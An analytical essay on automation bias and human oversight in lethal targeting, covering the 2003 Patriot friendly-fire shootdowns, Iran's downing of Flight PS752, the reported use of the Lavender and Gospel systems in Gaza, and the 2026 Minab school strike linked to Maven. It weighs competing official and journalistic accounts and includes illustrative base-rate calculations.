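Patriot batteries fire missiles from the ground at aircraft and other missiles. In semi-automatic mode, a battery fires only if an operator approves. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, which makes it an autonomous weapon with a person on the loop. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, worked on Patriot for more than 35 years. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. He argues that this mode did not suit the more crowded airspace in which Patriot operates, where aircraft are easier to misidentify.

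During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three aircrew. The shootdowns show how a false positive can lead to a missile launch, and the same error could bring down an airliner. Neither case shows risk moving from soldiers to civilians, because all three of the dead were military.

On the night of 22 March, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on a radar. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) explains that the computer's criteria covered the many anti-radiation missiles in use worldwide. These criteria were so broad that a jet coming in to land could match them. The inquiry board thought they should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq.

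The battery queried the Tornado's transponder and got no answer. The aircraft's encrypted code was not working, probably because of a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. The battery had not loaded the simpler code that all coalition aircraft used, which might have identified the Tornado. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew had little information from other units. The board calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning operation without a full link to headquarters.

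The crew had about one minute to decide. If they had waited, the Tornado's flight path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and the rules let them fire in self-defence. The missile killed both men on board. Hawley's account implies that Patriot was in automatic mode, while according to the Ministry's summary, the crew launched the missile, but in either case they accepted the computer's classification.

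Commanders then tried to add a check by putting the launchers on standby, so that someone could take a second look before anything fired, but they left the batteries in automatic mode. Soon afterwards the system showed a false ballistic missile track, which Hawley attributes to electromagnetic interference. The officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The officer meant only to prepare, but because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired without anyone having to approve the shot. With no ballistic missile to find, the interceptor's seeker locked on to a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, the third man to die in the Patriot shootdowns.

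An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley considered this unwarranted because he thought the board was judging with hindsight and the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, considered Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Patriot batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none of those missiles caused damage or deaths. But the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each Iraqi missile. The two mistaken shootdowns were a very small share of those flights but, by Hawley's count, two of Patriot's eleven engagements.

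The Board found that a largely automatic procedure designed for heavy missile attacks was poorly suited to airspace full of friendly aircraft. It called for more operator control, better sharing of information between air defence systems, and repairs to the encrypted identification system, which had also performed very poorly in training exercises. More control over the launch would have helped the F/A-18's pilot, but to protect the Tornado's crew, the soldiers on the ground also needed evidence besides the computer's classification of the aircraft.

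### Flight PS752: a launcher pointing the wrong way

On 8 January 2020, Iran fired missiles at American positions in Iraq and expected the United States to strike back. Iran's Revolutionary Guards had placed air defence units near Tehran's international airport on high alert, while airliners continued to take off. One of the units shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight PS752 shortly after take-off, killing all 176 people on board. Iran took several days to admit responsibility.

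The launcher was a Russian-designed Tor-M1 (Binnie 2020, in Janes). According to Iran's first report, its crew had misaligned it by 107 degrees, revised to 105 in the final report, and this error "initiated a hazard chain" (quoted by DW). The radar detected a real aircraft but displayed it in the wrong direction. According to Global Affairs Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021), an airliner coming from the airport to the south-east would probably have appeared to approach from the south-west, the direction of Iraq. Checking the screen again would have shown the same false direction, so the operator needed information from outside the launcher.

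By Iran's account, the operator tried to report the target to his command centre, but the message did not get through. WGBH's *Iranian Report Details Chain of Mistakes in Shooting Down Ukrainian Passenger Plane* (2020) lists his decision to fire without authorization among the causes. The Canadian investigators knew of nothing that contradicted this and thought it very unlikely that he had authority to launch without approval. They also concluded that he had probably mistaken the airliner for a threat.

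The investigators did not accept that the operator's mistakes were a sufficient explanation. The unit had been operating for six hours without anyone correcting its alignment. The investigators said that misalignment alone should not have led to a launch, because training, procedures and supervision exist to catch such errors, and Iran had disclosed little about any of them. Iran had also left the airspace open and given airlines no official warning. Its only precaution was to require military approval for each flight before take-off, but the unit still treated an approved flight as an enemy.

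Canada had a stake in its investigation's findings, because 55 of its citizens were among the dead and it was seeking reparations. Its team also used classified intelligence that outsiders cannot check, and acknowledged that only Iran had full access to the evidence. But its main criticism does not depend on that intelligence. Iran's authorities let airliners take off even though they knew that their air defences beside the airport were on high alert.

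### Why operators trust the system

Automation bias is the most obvious explanation for the Tornado shootdown, although the crew's isolation and the missing transponder reply also made the computer's label more convincing. Hawley traces the Army's trust in Patriot to the 1991 Gulf War, when operators used automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles. Despite reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, the Army came out of the war confident in the system. It then used less experienced crews and gave them less training. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning of the dangers of automated command and control. After the 2003 shootdowns, an Army investigator told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened.

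Hawley has an interest in showing that he was right, but the British inquiry and the Defense Science Board also found that the Army had trained crews to trust Patriot. He explains that operators who only monitor a machine struggle to step in because they have little to do for long periods, gradually lose practice and then have to understand an unusual situation within seconds. An Army general described the job to him as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Training had emphasised routine drills over difficult cases. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic.

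Experiments suggest that a little knowledge can make this worse. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an identification task set in a national security context, with advice from a human or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge tended to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. Reliance on the advice also varied with the difficulty of the task and how competent the researchers said the adviser was. The participants were members of the public whose lives did not depend on the answer, so the study cannot show how often a trained crew would rely too much on a machine. But it supports Hawley's view that operators need enough training to learn when the machine fails.

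Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, argues for keeping a person in the loop. If a weapon must wait for approval before each engagement, the operator can halt it after one error, while a faulty autonomous weapon might keep attacking until it runs out of ammunition. The potential damage depends on how dangerous the task is and how long the fault takes to correct. This is a good argument for requiring approval, but it assumes that the operator can recognise an error. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had no independent picture of the airspace, and the Vincennes crew made the most serious errors themselves.

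Operators can also trust a machine too little. Hawley accepts that a large missile attack could overwhelm people who insisted on approving every shot, and he supports a high level of automation against such attacks. He objects to using the same settings when nearly everything in the sky is friendly.

### Fear for one's own unit

Fear leads crews to spend less time checking a target, because they are in danger themselves if they wait too long. Crowe and Carlucci attributed the mistakes on the Vincennes to sailors who "weren't about to take chances with their own ship's safety", in the words of the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. When a crew skips a check to protect itself, whoever is in the aircraft bears the risk of a mistake.

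A simple calculation shows how much this can matter. Let p be the probability that an approaching aircraft will attack, S the number of sailors it would kill and C the number of people on board if it is an airliner. Holding fire costs p × S lives on average, and firing costs (1 − p) × C civilian lives. Firing therefore saves lives overall only if:

p > C ÷ (C + S)

Suppose an attack would kill 40 sailors, an invented figure, and the airliner carries 290 people. The captain should fire only if the probability of an attack is above 88%. If he counts each passenger as one tenth of a sailor, the threshold falls to 42%. No captain has such exact numbers, and an aircraft that does not attack may still be military. But valuing his crew more highly than the passengers can lead him to fire on much weaker evidence.

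Fear does not excuse the Vincennes adviser's failure to check the altitude readout, because looking at it would have taken a second or two and added almost no danger to the ship.

People can also build the same preference into a weapon in advance. Patriot's broad criteria and self-defence rules made a battery less likely to miss an anti-radiation missile but more likely to shoot down a friendly jet. After a battery shot down the F/A-18, the US Air Force barred the batteries from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. This made friendly aircraft safer. It also left soldiers on the ground more exposed, because a ballistic missile can arrive before a crew has time to get permission, though Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles after the change.

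The authorities in Tehran made the more important choice before the operator saw anything on his screen, when they kept the airspace open. This exposed airline passengers to any mistake their own air defence crews might make. The authorities could have closed the airspace, which would have kept passengers away from the launchers while leaving the air defences in place. Canadian investigators had information suggesting that senior officials had put defence ahead of the safety of civilian flights.

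After the Vincennes shootdown, Fogarty proposed telling Iran that US ships would presume an aircraft crossing the Gulf to or from Iran harmless only if it flew above 25,000 feet. Helicopters and small aircraft would be exempt if they announced themselves by radio. Flight 655 had been climbing to 14,000 feet, its assigned altitude for a half-hour trip. Crist rejected the proposed message because the United States was already raising the matter through the UN's civil aviation agency. The rule would have given American crews a clearer test for identifying aircraft, but made airline pilots responsible for showing that they were not attacking.

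## Gaza, from 2023: machine-generated targets and brief human checks

On 7 October 2023, Hamas and allied armed groups attacked southern Israel, killing about 1,200 people and taking roughly 250 hostages. Israel then bombed Gaza more heavily than in any earlier war there. By 10 November it had attacked 15,000 targets, about four times as many per day as in 2014. Intelligence officers used software to find targets at that speed, and three programs became widely known:

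- The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) suggests buildings and other sites to attack.
- Lavender reportedly scores people by how likely they are to be militants.
- "Where's Daddy?" reportedly tracks those people and alerts officers when they enter their homes.

These are decision-support systems, not autonomous weapons, because a person must order each strike, but how much that person checks is disputed. Israeli officers did not have to decide whether to stop an incoming attack, as the air defence crews did, yet one said he spent about 20 seconds on each man Lavender had marked. The air force bombed many of these men at home with their families.

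Most public knowledge of the programs comes from the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham's reporting in +972 Magazine. *‘A mass assassination factory’* (November 2023) described the Gospel. *‘Lavender’* (April 2024) described the other two, relying on six anonymous intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with AI targeting. The Israeli military denies central parts of what they said.

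### From data to strike, by the officers' account

The Gospel increased the number of targets the army produced. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said the army had sometimes produced 50 targets a year in Gaza, but that its AI-based targeting centre produced 100 a day during the fighting in May 2021. An officer who worked there said superiors judged his unit by how many targets it generated.

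Lavender did something similar for people. Before the war, an officer had to build a case against each person whom the army wanted to kill at home, and the army reserved such strikes for senior commanders. After 7 October it decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing this way. It did not know who most of the junior members were. According to the officers, it then worked as follows:

1. The army fed Lavender data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, another armed group.
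2. Lavender looked for the same features among most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, gives examples of features such a machine could use, including frequent changes of phone or membership of a WhatsApp group with a known militant.
3. Officers chose a threshold and treated everyone above it as a potential target. At its peak this produced about 37,000 people.
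4. An officer checked that the person was a man, often by listening to his voice.
5. "Where's Daddy?" tracked the man's location and sent an alert when he entered his family's house.
6. Another program estimated how many civilians were inside.
7. If the estimate was within the permitted limit, the air force could bomb the house.

The army had used Lavender only as an aid until about two weeks into the war. Intelligence staff then checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had marked and found it was right about their links to Hamas in 90% of cases. From then on, the officers said, they had to treat its output much like an order, with no duty to look at the underlying intelligence. Automation bias therefore does not fully explain the brief checks, because by this account the army had decided that officers did not have to do more.

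A common error arose when a militant gave his phone to a son, a brother or a stranger, which the voice check could not reveal. Even so, B., as Abraham calls the officer who described the 20-second check, trusted the statistics more than he trusted a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. That is a serious argument for using a machine to choose targets more calmly, but it doesn't justify a shorter check afterwards.

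### What the Israeli military says

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejects this account. In a statement last updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) calls it "completely false" that the programs select targets autonomously or that the army uses them to strike unlawfully. It describes Lavender as a database that organises and cross-references existing intelligence about members of armed groups, and says that being listed there is not enough to make someone a target. It says the Gospel suggests objects for an analyst to research.

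The military says the analyst must examine each suggestion independently and an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target. A commander then weighs the military advantage of that attack against the expected harm to civilians before deciding whether to strike. In an earlier statement, printed in The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), the military denied using AI to predict whether someone is a terrorist. It also said that most of its munitions are precision-guided and that aircraft computers make unguided bombs accurate too. The military also told reporters that the tools had, if anything, "minimized collateral damage", according to The Jerusalem Post.

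The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because units may not have followed the procedures that the military describes, and the officers are reporting what they did. The military's denial that it tries to predict who is a militant is the least convincing part of its account. In a 2023 lecture in Tel Aviv, the head of Unit 8200's AI centre described a system that ranks people by their likeness to known militants, with officers setting the threshold. He also stressed that people make the final decisions.

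Kingsley (2024), in *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians*, supports parts of both versions. He and other New York Times reporters interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials and reviewed dozens of military records. Their sources described Lavender much as the military does, as a database of suspected militants' phone numbers and addresses. Some officers said they confirmed a target only after hearing the man talk about his role in Hamas's military wing. Three said that in certain units a listing in Lavender was enough to confirm a target. The military replied that this was never its policy. The 20-second check is therefore a credible account of how some officers worked, but not of how the whole army did.

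The officers' accounts also conflict over timing. The army reportedly approved the sweeping use of Lavender about two weeks into the war, yet one officer said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two, while others described a longer campaign. If the first officer was right, Lavender was approved too late to explain many of the early deaths. Israel also bombed what it called "power targets", mainly high-rises and public buildings, which made up half of the targets it bombed in the first five days.

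### What 2025 and 2026 added

Estimating who was in a building was still a problem in June 2025. +972 Magazine's *Investigations* summarises a report that the army was relying on an algorithm it knew to be inaccurate when it declared neighbourhoods empty before bombing them.

Two months later, +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians* disclosed figures from a classified intelligence database. The database named 47,653 people as active in the two groups' military wings. By May 2025, the army believed it had killed about 8,900 of them, and Gaza's health ministry had counted 53,000 dead in total. If everyone else was a civilian, civilians made up 83% of the dead. Intelligence sources said the database missed fighters whom nobody had identified by name. Including them would lower the civilian share, while including uncounted civilian dead would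 raise it. The military did not dispute the figures at first, but later called them incorrect without explaining why. The percentage covers every kind of attack, so it does not measure how often Lavender was wrong.

Taylor Kate Woodcock, a lawyer, and Rainer Rehak, a computer scientist, published a study of Lavender in June 2026. In the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), Rehak described Lavender's method as positive-unlabeled learning. The software starts with a few confirmed militants and a large population whose status is unconfirmed, then scores each person by statistical likeness to the confirmed cases. A militant's brother or a police officer may therefore score highly. Rehak relied on journalists' investigations for much of what he knows about the system, so his account clarifies the earlier reporting more than it corroborates it.

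Abraham returned to the subject in *‘NAZA’* (Abraham and Szor, 2026), a documentary named after the army's Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. The film presents its testimony as proof that the killing of civilians was calculated and intentional. Zlochin (2026), in *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel*, counters that the army designed the system to minimise casualties, and doubts that the witnesses had first-hand knowledge of the decisions. Grobman (2026), in *NAZA’s allegation of a system*, objects that intelligence and casualty estimates were only inputs to a commander's decision. This is a fair caution about analysts, who may not know what a commander weighed, but it is a weaker answer on the number of civilian deaths allowed, because the New York Times confirmed the orders with officers who knew about them, and the military acknowledged that its rules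 had changed.

### Why rare targets produce many false positives

Fighters are a small minority of any population, so even a good classifier that searches for them will also flag many other people. In an example with invented numbers, 3% of 1,000,000 adults are fighters, and a classifier catches 95% of the fighters but wrongly flags 5% of everyone else.

| | Fighters | Others | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
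| Flagged | 28,500 | 48,500 | 77,000 |
| Not flagged | 1,500 | 921,500 | 923,000 |
| All adults | 30,000 | 970,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 37% of the people flagged are fighters, because the other adults are so numerous that 5% of them outnumber 95% of the fighters. In general, let p be the share of fighters in the population, s the share of fighters whom the classifier flags and f the share of others whom it flags. Then:

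share of flagged people who are fighters = (s × p) ÷ (s × p + f × (1 − p))

The 3% figure is a plausible order of magnitude because the army's database contains 47,653 names, about 2% of Gaza's population and a larger share of its adults. The classifier in the example could wrongly flag only about 0.3% of non-fighters, or some 3,200 people, if 90% of the people it flags are to be fighters.

Intelligence staff reportedly drew their sample from people Lavender had already marked, so their 90% corresponds to the result of the formula and already reflects how rare fighters are. The 37% is therefore not an estimate for Lavender. If the 90% held for all 37,000 people, about 3,700 had no link to Hamas. The Lieber Institute, which studies the law of war at West Point, notes that the reported error rate could mean thousands of misidentified civilians.

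There are good reasons to doubt it held. The sample tested for links to Hamas, which also runs Gaza's police and civil defence, but the law allows attacks on members of its military wing. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included civil defence workers, which would have taught the software to mark people like them.

Officers also changed the threshold. B. said that on days without enough targets, they attacked people with lower scores. Suppose that in the invented example, a lower threshold catches 98% of fighters instead of 95%, but wrongly flags 10% of other people instead of 5%. The change would add 900 fighters and 48,500 other people, so fewer than 2% of the new targets would be fighters. A sample taken before the change would not show this. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* found no indication that the army had a process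 for correcting the model while using it.

Checking a target's sex removes some errors. If all the fighters in the original example are men and half of the wrongly flagged people are women, the check spares 24,250 women and raises the share of fighters among those still flagged to 54%. The check doesn't catch the other 24,250 errors, because those people are men.

### Civilians killed beside a correct target

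An error rate of 10% counts the people whom the software marked wrongly, but not those who die because they were near a target. One officer, A., gave the example of a house with one militant and ten civilians. Suppose the air force bombs 100 such houses, but Lavender was right about only 90 of the marked men. The bombs kill 90 militants, ten wrongly marked men and 1,000 other civilians. A perfect classifier would have prevented ten of the strikes and saved 110 civilians, but the other 900 would still have died. Most of those 900 might have lived if the army had waited for the militants to leave home.

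People chose to bomb suspected militants at home. The officers said the army did this because it was easier to find them there, and that in most cases nobody was using the house for military activity. Israel says Hamas hides its fighters and weapons among civilians, and the officers agreed that it often does, but a man asleep at home is in a different position from one firing a rocket from a residential building.

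People also decided how many civilians an attack could kill. Israeli protocols had four levels, which allowed officers to risk no civilian deaths, or up to five, ten or twenty. At 1 pm on 7 October 2023, the military leadership made twenty the standard limit, even for strikes on the lowest-ranking fighters, and let mid-ranking officers approve the strikes. In earlier wars with Hamas, officers could sometimes risk up to five deaths, and only rarely ten or more. Abraham's sources put the limit for a junior militant at 15 or 20 and said that it later changed several times. The army several times approved strikes on senior commanders that it expected to kill more than 100 civilians. One source said it authorised about 300 deaths in an attempt to kill Ayman Nofal, a brigade commander.

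A limit of this kind can restrain officers if they still ask whether each target is worth the expected deaths. According to A., officers did not ask this and treated the limit as advance permission. The military says it assesses every strike individually. In *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, Ben Daniel (2026) mainly argues that even careful individual assessments can add up to a very large number of deaths. He considers the campaign a genocide, which Israel denies, but this argument does not depend on that charge. On 8 October the army did set a total, allowing strikes to endanger up to 500 civilians a day, but it removed this limit two days later.

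The limits also depended on estimates of how many people were inside. Officers usually took the number of people who had lived in a building before the war and reduced it by the share of the neighbourhood that seemed to have left, which they judged mainly from phone signals. In November 2023 an Israeli strike on a tunnel in Gaza City hit the Malaka family's house, where 16 people had lived before the war. This method would have given an estimate of only a handful of people, but relatives had taken shelter there and 52 people were inside. By the surviving brothers' count, at least 42 died. A better version of Lavender would not have helped them, because the army was aiming at a tunnel.

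Three of Abraham's sources said the army used only unguided bombs on junior militants, to save expensive ones. These often destroyed the whole house. Targets could also leave before the strike. One source recalled a man who was at home at 8 pm but had moved by 3 am, when the air force bombed the building with two other families inside. For junior targets, the army also stopped checking afterwards whom it had killed, according to the part of the investigation that Green Social Thought republished. It therefore lost its best way to discover that a target or an estimate had been wrong. By December 2024 the army was known to have dismissed only two officers over the air campaign, both for a drone strike on foreign aid workers, and nobody had faced charges.

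### Whether soldiers' safety drove these choices

Israeli philosophers had argued for years about how much danger soldiers should accept to spare civilians, but the officers who chose these targets mostly gave reasons other than protecting soldiers. A. answered "Lethality" when Abraham asked him for the security rationale behind the limit of 20. Others mentioned saving time and bombs, superiors shouting for more targets, and revenge. According to an account that Ben Daniel cites, the prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, asked two days into the war why the air force had struck 1,500 targets and not 5,000. When told that the army did not have that many approved targets, he said he did not care about targets and wanted buildings brought down.

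A senior officer told the New York Times that the leadership changed the rules because it believed Israel faced an existential threat, with Hamas fighters still inside the country and an invasion from Lebanon possible. By this account, the change was meant to protect Israeli civilians as well as soldiers.

There is better evidence that troops' safety mattered once the ground invasion was near. Intelligence units in the infantry divisions preparing to enter Gaza had to locate tens of thousands of low-ranking militants, and each one killed beforehand was one fewer for the infantry to face. From 5 November, the military required officers to get special permission to endanger more than ten civilians in a strike on a low-ranking militant, unless he posed an imminent threat to Israeli infantry. In effect, officers could risk more civilian lives when soldiers were in danger.

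Bombing each man's house transferred risk from soldiers to civilians compared with a raid, because sending troops to capture or kill him would have been far more dangerous for the troops. Compared with a more careful air strike, the bombing protected soldiers much less. An analyst at a base in Israel can listen to another call without endangering himself, and a pilot is no safer carrying an unguided bomb. In this second comparison, the ratio that Luban proposes has a large added danger to civilians and a danger avoided by soldiers that is close to zero.

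The army was short of analysts' time and chose to save it on the cases where it knew least about the target. The best defense of this choice is that slower checks would have left more militants alive when the infantry arrived. But checking each of 37,000 people for one hour would take 37,000 hours, which a hypothetical team of 300 analysts could complete in about 16 eight-hour days. They would have needed more time to check again before each strike.

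B. thought that the bombing had made Israelis safer in the short term but would make them less safe later, because Hamas would find it easier to recruit from bereaved families. American intelligence estimated that Hamas recruited 15,000 people during the war, more than the 8,900 militants the Israeli army believed it had killed by May 2025. The estimates do not show how many joined because of a strike on their family.

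## Minab, 2026: a school on a target list

On 28 February 2026, the first morning of the American and Israeli war on Iran, US Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. A United Nations fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children. Shalev (2026) reports in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* that fifteen of the children were six years old. Minab's prosecutor put the death toll at 156, Iranian state media put it at 168, and some reports put it as high as 175.

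A Tomahawk flies to coordinates that people have chosen, and people approved this strike, so it was not an attack by an autonomous weapon. If artificial intelligence played a part, it was earlier, in Maven, a decision-support system that American officers used to prepare targets. Israeli officers in Gaza reportedly spent seconds on each man their software had marked. In Minab, by contrast, the target was a building, and the American military had about ten years to notice that it had become a school.

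### How the school became a target

The school building once belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. According to *When Intelligence Fails* (Orenstein, 2026), the Iranians fenced it off from the base between 2013 and 2016, removed the watchtowers and opened three public entrances. They also painted a sports field on the asphalt and decorated the walls in blue and pink. The school had maintained an online presence for years.

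Amnesty International's *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) includes a satellite image from 1 December 2025, three months before the strike, that shows the walled-off school with people in front of it. It also shows that the IRGC had been building next door, adding walls, gates and two probable guard positions. The base was still a lawful target, so American planners had good reason to look at this block, and a recent image would have shown them where the base ended.

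The Defense Intelligence Agency, which supplies the US armed forces with intelligence on foreign militaries, still listed the building as part of the base. *We Own the Minab Strike* (Lawyers, Guns & Money, 2026) quotes a New York Times report that officers at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used the agency's outdated data to create the coordinates for the strike. An analyst had reportedly left a note about the site, but in a software tool with no link to the target database, so the database entry showed only the old label. CNN's sources said in July that the military had also bypassed warnings to move faster.

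American doctrine calls for officers to check a target well before anyone fires. Orenstein, a retired army lawyer, explains that in the second of six targeting phases, they must confirm from all sources of intelligence that an object is currently a lawful target. They may not simply accept a label from a database. Military lawyers then review the target and a commander approves it. But a lawyer who reviewed the Minab strike using the DIA's entry would have seen the target listed as a naval building beside a naval base and had no reason to object. Approval by several people adds very little protection if they all rely on the same record. The Pentagon has not made public who approved this target or what they saw.

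American and Israeli air strikes began at 9:45 local time. A satellite photographed Minab at 10:23, apparently before the missiles arrived. The provincial governor said they hit the school at 10:45. Between 170 and 264 pupils were there, most of them girls aged 7 to 12. According to Orenstein, the principal moved children into a prayer room after the first impact and called parents to come and collect them. The second missile hit the prayer room, and a third probably landed close by. Seven parents were among the dead.

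Some of these details are uncertain. Iran's government had shut down the internet, so Amnesty International could not speak directly to witnesses or bereaved families. Later reports mention two missiles, not three. The origin of the missiles is much clearer. A video shows a Tomahawk hitting the base next door on the same day, experts matched fragments from the school to the same weapon, and the United States is the only country in the war known to use it.

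Orenstein wants investigators to establish whether anyone looked at the result of the first strike before the next missile arrived. If the planners programmed all the missiles together, nobody had a chance to act on that result.

### What Maven may have contributed

The American company Palantir supplies the Maven Smart System, which combines satellite images, intelligence records and other data to help officers select targets. The system helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). That is an average of one target every 86 seconds, but officers could have spent longer on each because many people worked at once and planners had presumably chosen many of the fixed sites before the war.

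No public evidence shows that Maven itself classified the school as military. The DIA's label dated from when the building belonged to the base, so the missiles could have hit the school without any error by the software. Orenstein suggests that if Maven or a similar tool took in the agency's labels without verifying them, it may have passed the error on with "a false aura of analytical confidence". Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues more firmly that, although AI may not have created the faulty intelligence, it turned that intelligence into decisions at unprecedented speed and left fewer opportunities to verify it.

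This is plausible. An officer reading a paper file may notice that a photograph is ten years old. On a screen that lists hundreds of targets in one format, a label from 2013 can look as current as one from last week unless the software shows the date. But nobody outside the inquiry knows what Maven displayed for this building.

Maven reportedly ran Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, at the time of the strike. In June, more than three months later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026). Even with a human making that decision, oversight could have been weak if the person saw only the old label.

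### Four accounts of the cause

The first explanation became public in March, when the New York Times reported on the military's preliminary inquiry. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* quotes the description of the strike as a "common – but sometimes devastating – human error in wartime". CNN reported on the warnings in July. In September, Bloomberg published what officials involved in the Pentagon's full inquiry had told it. Erfan (2026) summarises Bloomberg's report in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*. Palantir's denial appears in Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

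| When | Who | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| March | Officials describing the preliminary inquiry | Outdated data and ordinary human error, not the technology |
| July | CNN's sources | The military bypassed warnings for the sake of speed |
| September | Officials involved in the full inquiry, speaking to Bloomberg | Flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI |
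| September | Palantir | No evidence that its software was at fault |

These accounts overlap more than they conflict. The officials who spoke in March and those who spoke in September all blamed old information. They disagree about why nobody caught the error, but "human error" and "reliance on AI" may describe the same event, in which an officer accepted what the software presented. Völkerrechtsblog similarly doubts that anyone can separate human error from systems that shape how officers process intelligence and make decisions.

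Palantir's denial could also be true, because a program that displays a wrong label it was given is working as designed. But the denial does not address the criticism that officers relied on the program for work they should have done themselves. According to Erfan, that work used to take human analysts hours.

Each source has something to gain from its account. Palantir sells the software. Officials who blame a computer or a staff shortage shift some of the blame away from the officers who prepared the target, while those who blame ordinary human error protect a system the military wants to keep using. The September account deserves more weight than the March one because investigators had six more months, but it comes from unnamed officials describing a document the public has not seen. Erfan's headline that the Pentagon "blames AI" goes too far, because the Pentagon has published no conclusion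 and his own summary lists AI as one of several causes.

### Speed and the number of wrong targets

A larger target list produces more mistakes unless the checks improve at the same time. Let N be the number of targets, e the share of records that wrongly list a civilian site as military, and c the share of those errors that officers catch before a strike. The expected number of civilian sites struck by mistake is then:

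N × e × (1 − c)

The figures below are invented, and they assume that 1% of records contain such an error.

| Targets | Share of errors caught | Civilian sites struck |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 90% | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 90% | 1 |
| 1,000 | 50% | 5 |
| 1,000 | 99% | 0.1 |

If officers catch 90% of the errors in a target list, and still do when the list is ten times as long, the military makes ten times as many mistakes. If they are hurried and catch only half of the errors in the longer list, it makes fifty times as many. To keep the number of mistakes the same, they would have to catch 99% of the errors while working faster.

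Nobody has published the system's error rate, though a defender could argue that one school among more than 1,000 targets is a low one. In a July letter to Israel's government, posted by the UN human rights office (OHCHR, 2026), a group of UN human rights experts cited reports that the fighting had affected 1,507 schools and that it had killed at least 3,375 civilians by 6 April. Those figures include harm from attacks on lawful targets nearby, so they can't be used to work out how many targets were misclassified. Even a very low error rate is little reassurance if officers could have avoided the error by looking at a recent photograph.

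Attacking many targets at once gives the enemy less time to move its weapons or shoot back, which protects the attacker's own forces and perhaps civilians in cities within range of the enemy's missiles. This is a strong reason to strike a mobile missile launcher quickly, but a much weaker one for a building that had stood on the same block for years, especially since the United States and Israel chose when the war would begin. Planners could have checked the building in the weeks beforehand. If they had run out of time, they could have attacked the rest of the base and left that building for later.

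The Tomahawk kept American pilots out of danger, but that does not explain why the school was on the target list. As in Gaza, skipping a proper check saved analysts time but protected almost none of the attacker's forces, and it put civilians at greater risk.

The same fault could occur with an autonomous weapon. If a target profile or a map had listed the Minab building as a naval facility, even a weapon that recognised buildings perfectly would have struck it.

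### What the UN mission found

The UN Human Rights Council created the fact-finding mission on Iran in 2022. The Bangladeshi jurist Sara Hossain chairs its panel of independent experts. Their report, A/HRC/63/61, became public in September 2026. On Minab, the mission found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. That standard is lower than the proof beyond reasonable doubt that a criminal court requires. The report, which is not legally binding, also accuses Iran's government of crimes against humanity against its own people.

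The mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. It ruled out a stray missile and accidental damage from the attack on the base. Because the missiles were aimed at the school, the legal question is whether the school was a military target, and the mission found no evidence that anyone used it for military purposes. If missiles aimed at the base had damaged the school, the question would instead have been whether the attack was proportionate.

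According to the UN mission, the United States fired "while being aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object" (quoted in AsiaOne, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, 2026). The mission calls this recklessness, which it says goes beyond negligence. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, writes that the United States "intentionally targeted a school building". That is accurate about the building, but readers could take it to mean that the planners knew children were inside, which the mission did not find.

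"Indiscriminate" usually describes attacks that are not directed at a specific military target, such as shelling a whole town. The word may seem odd for precise missiles that hit the building their planners had selected. One way to understand the finding is that an attacker who does not check what a building is cannot claim to be directing a missile at a military target, however accurate the missile is.

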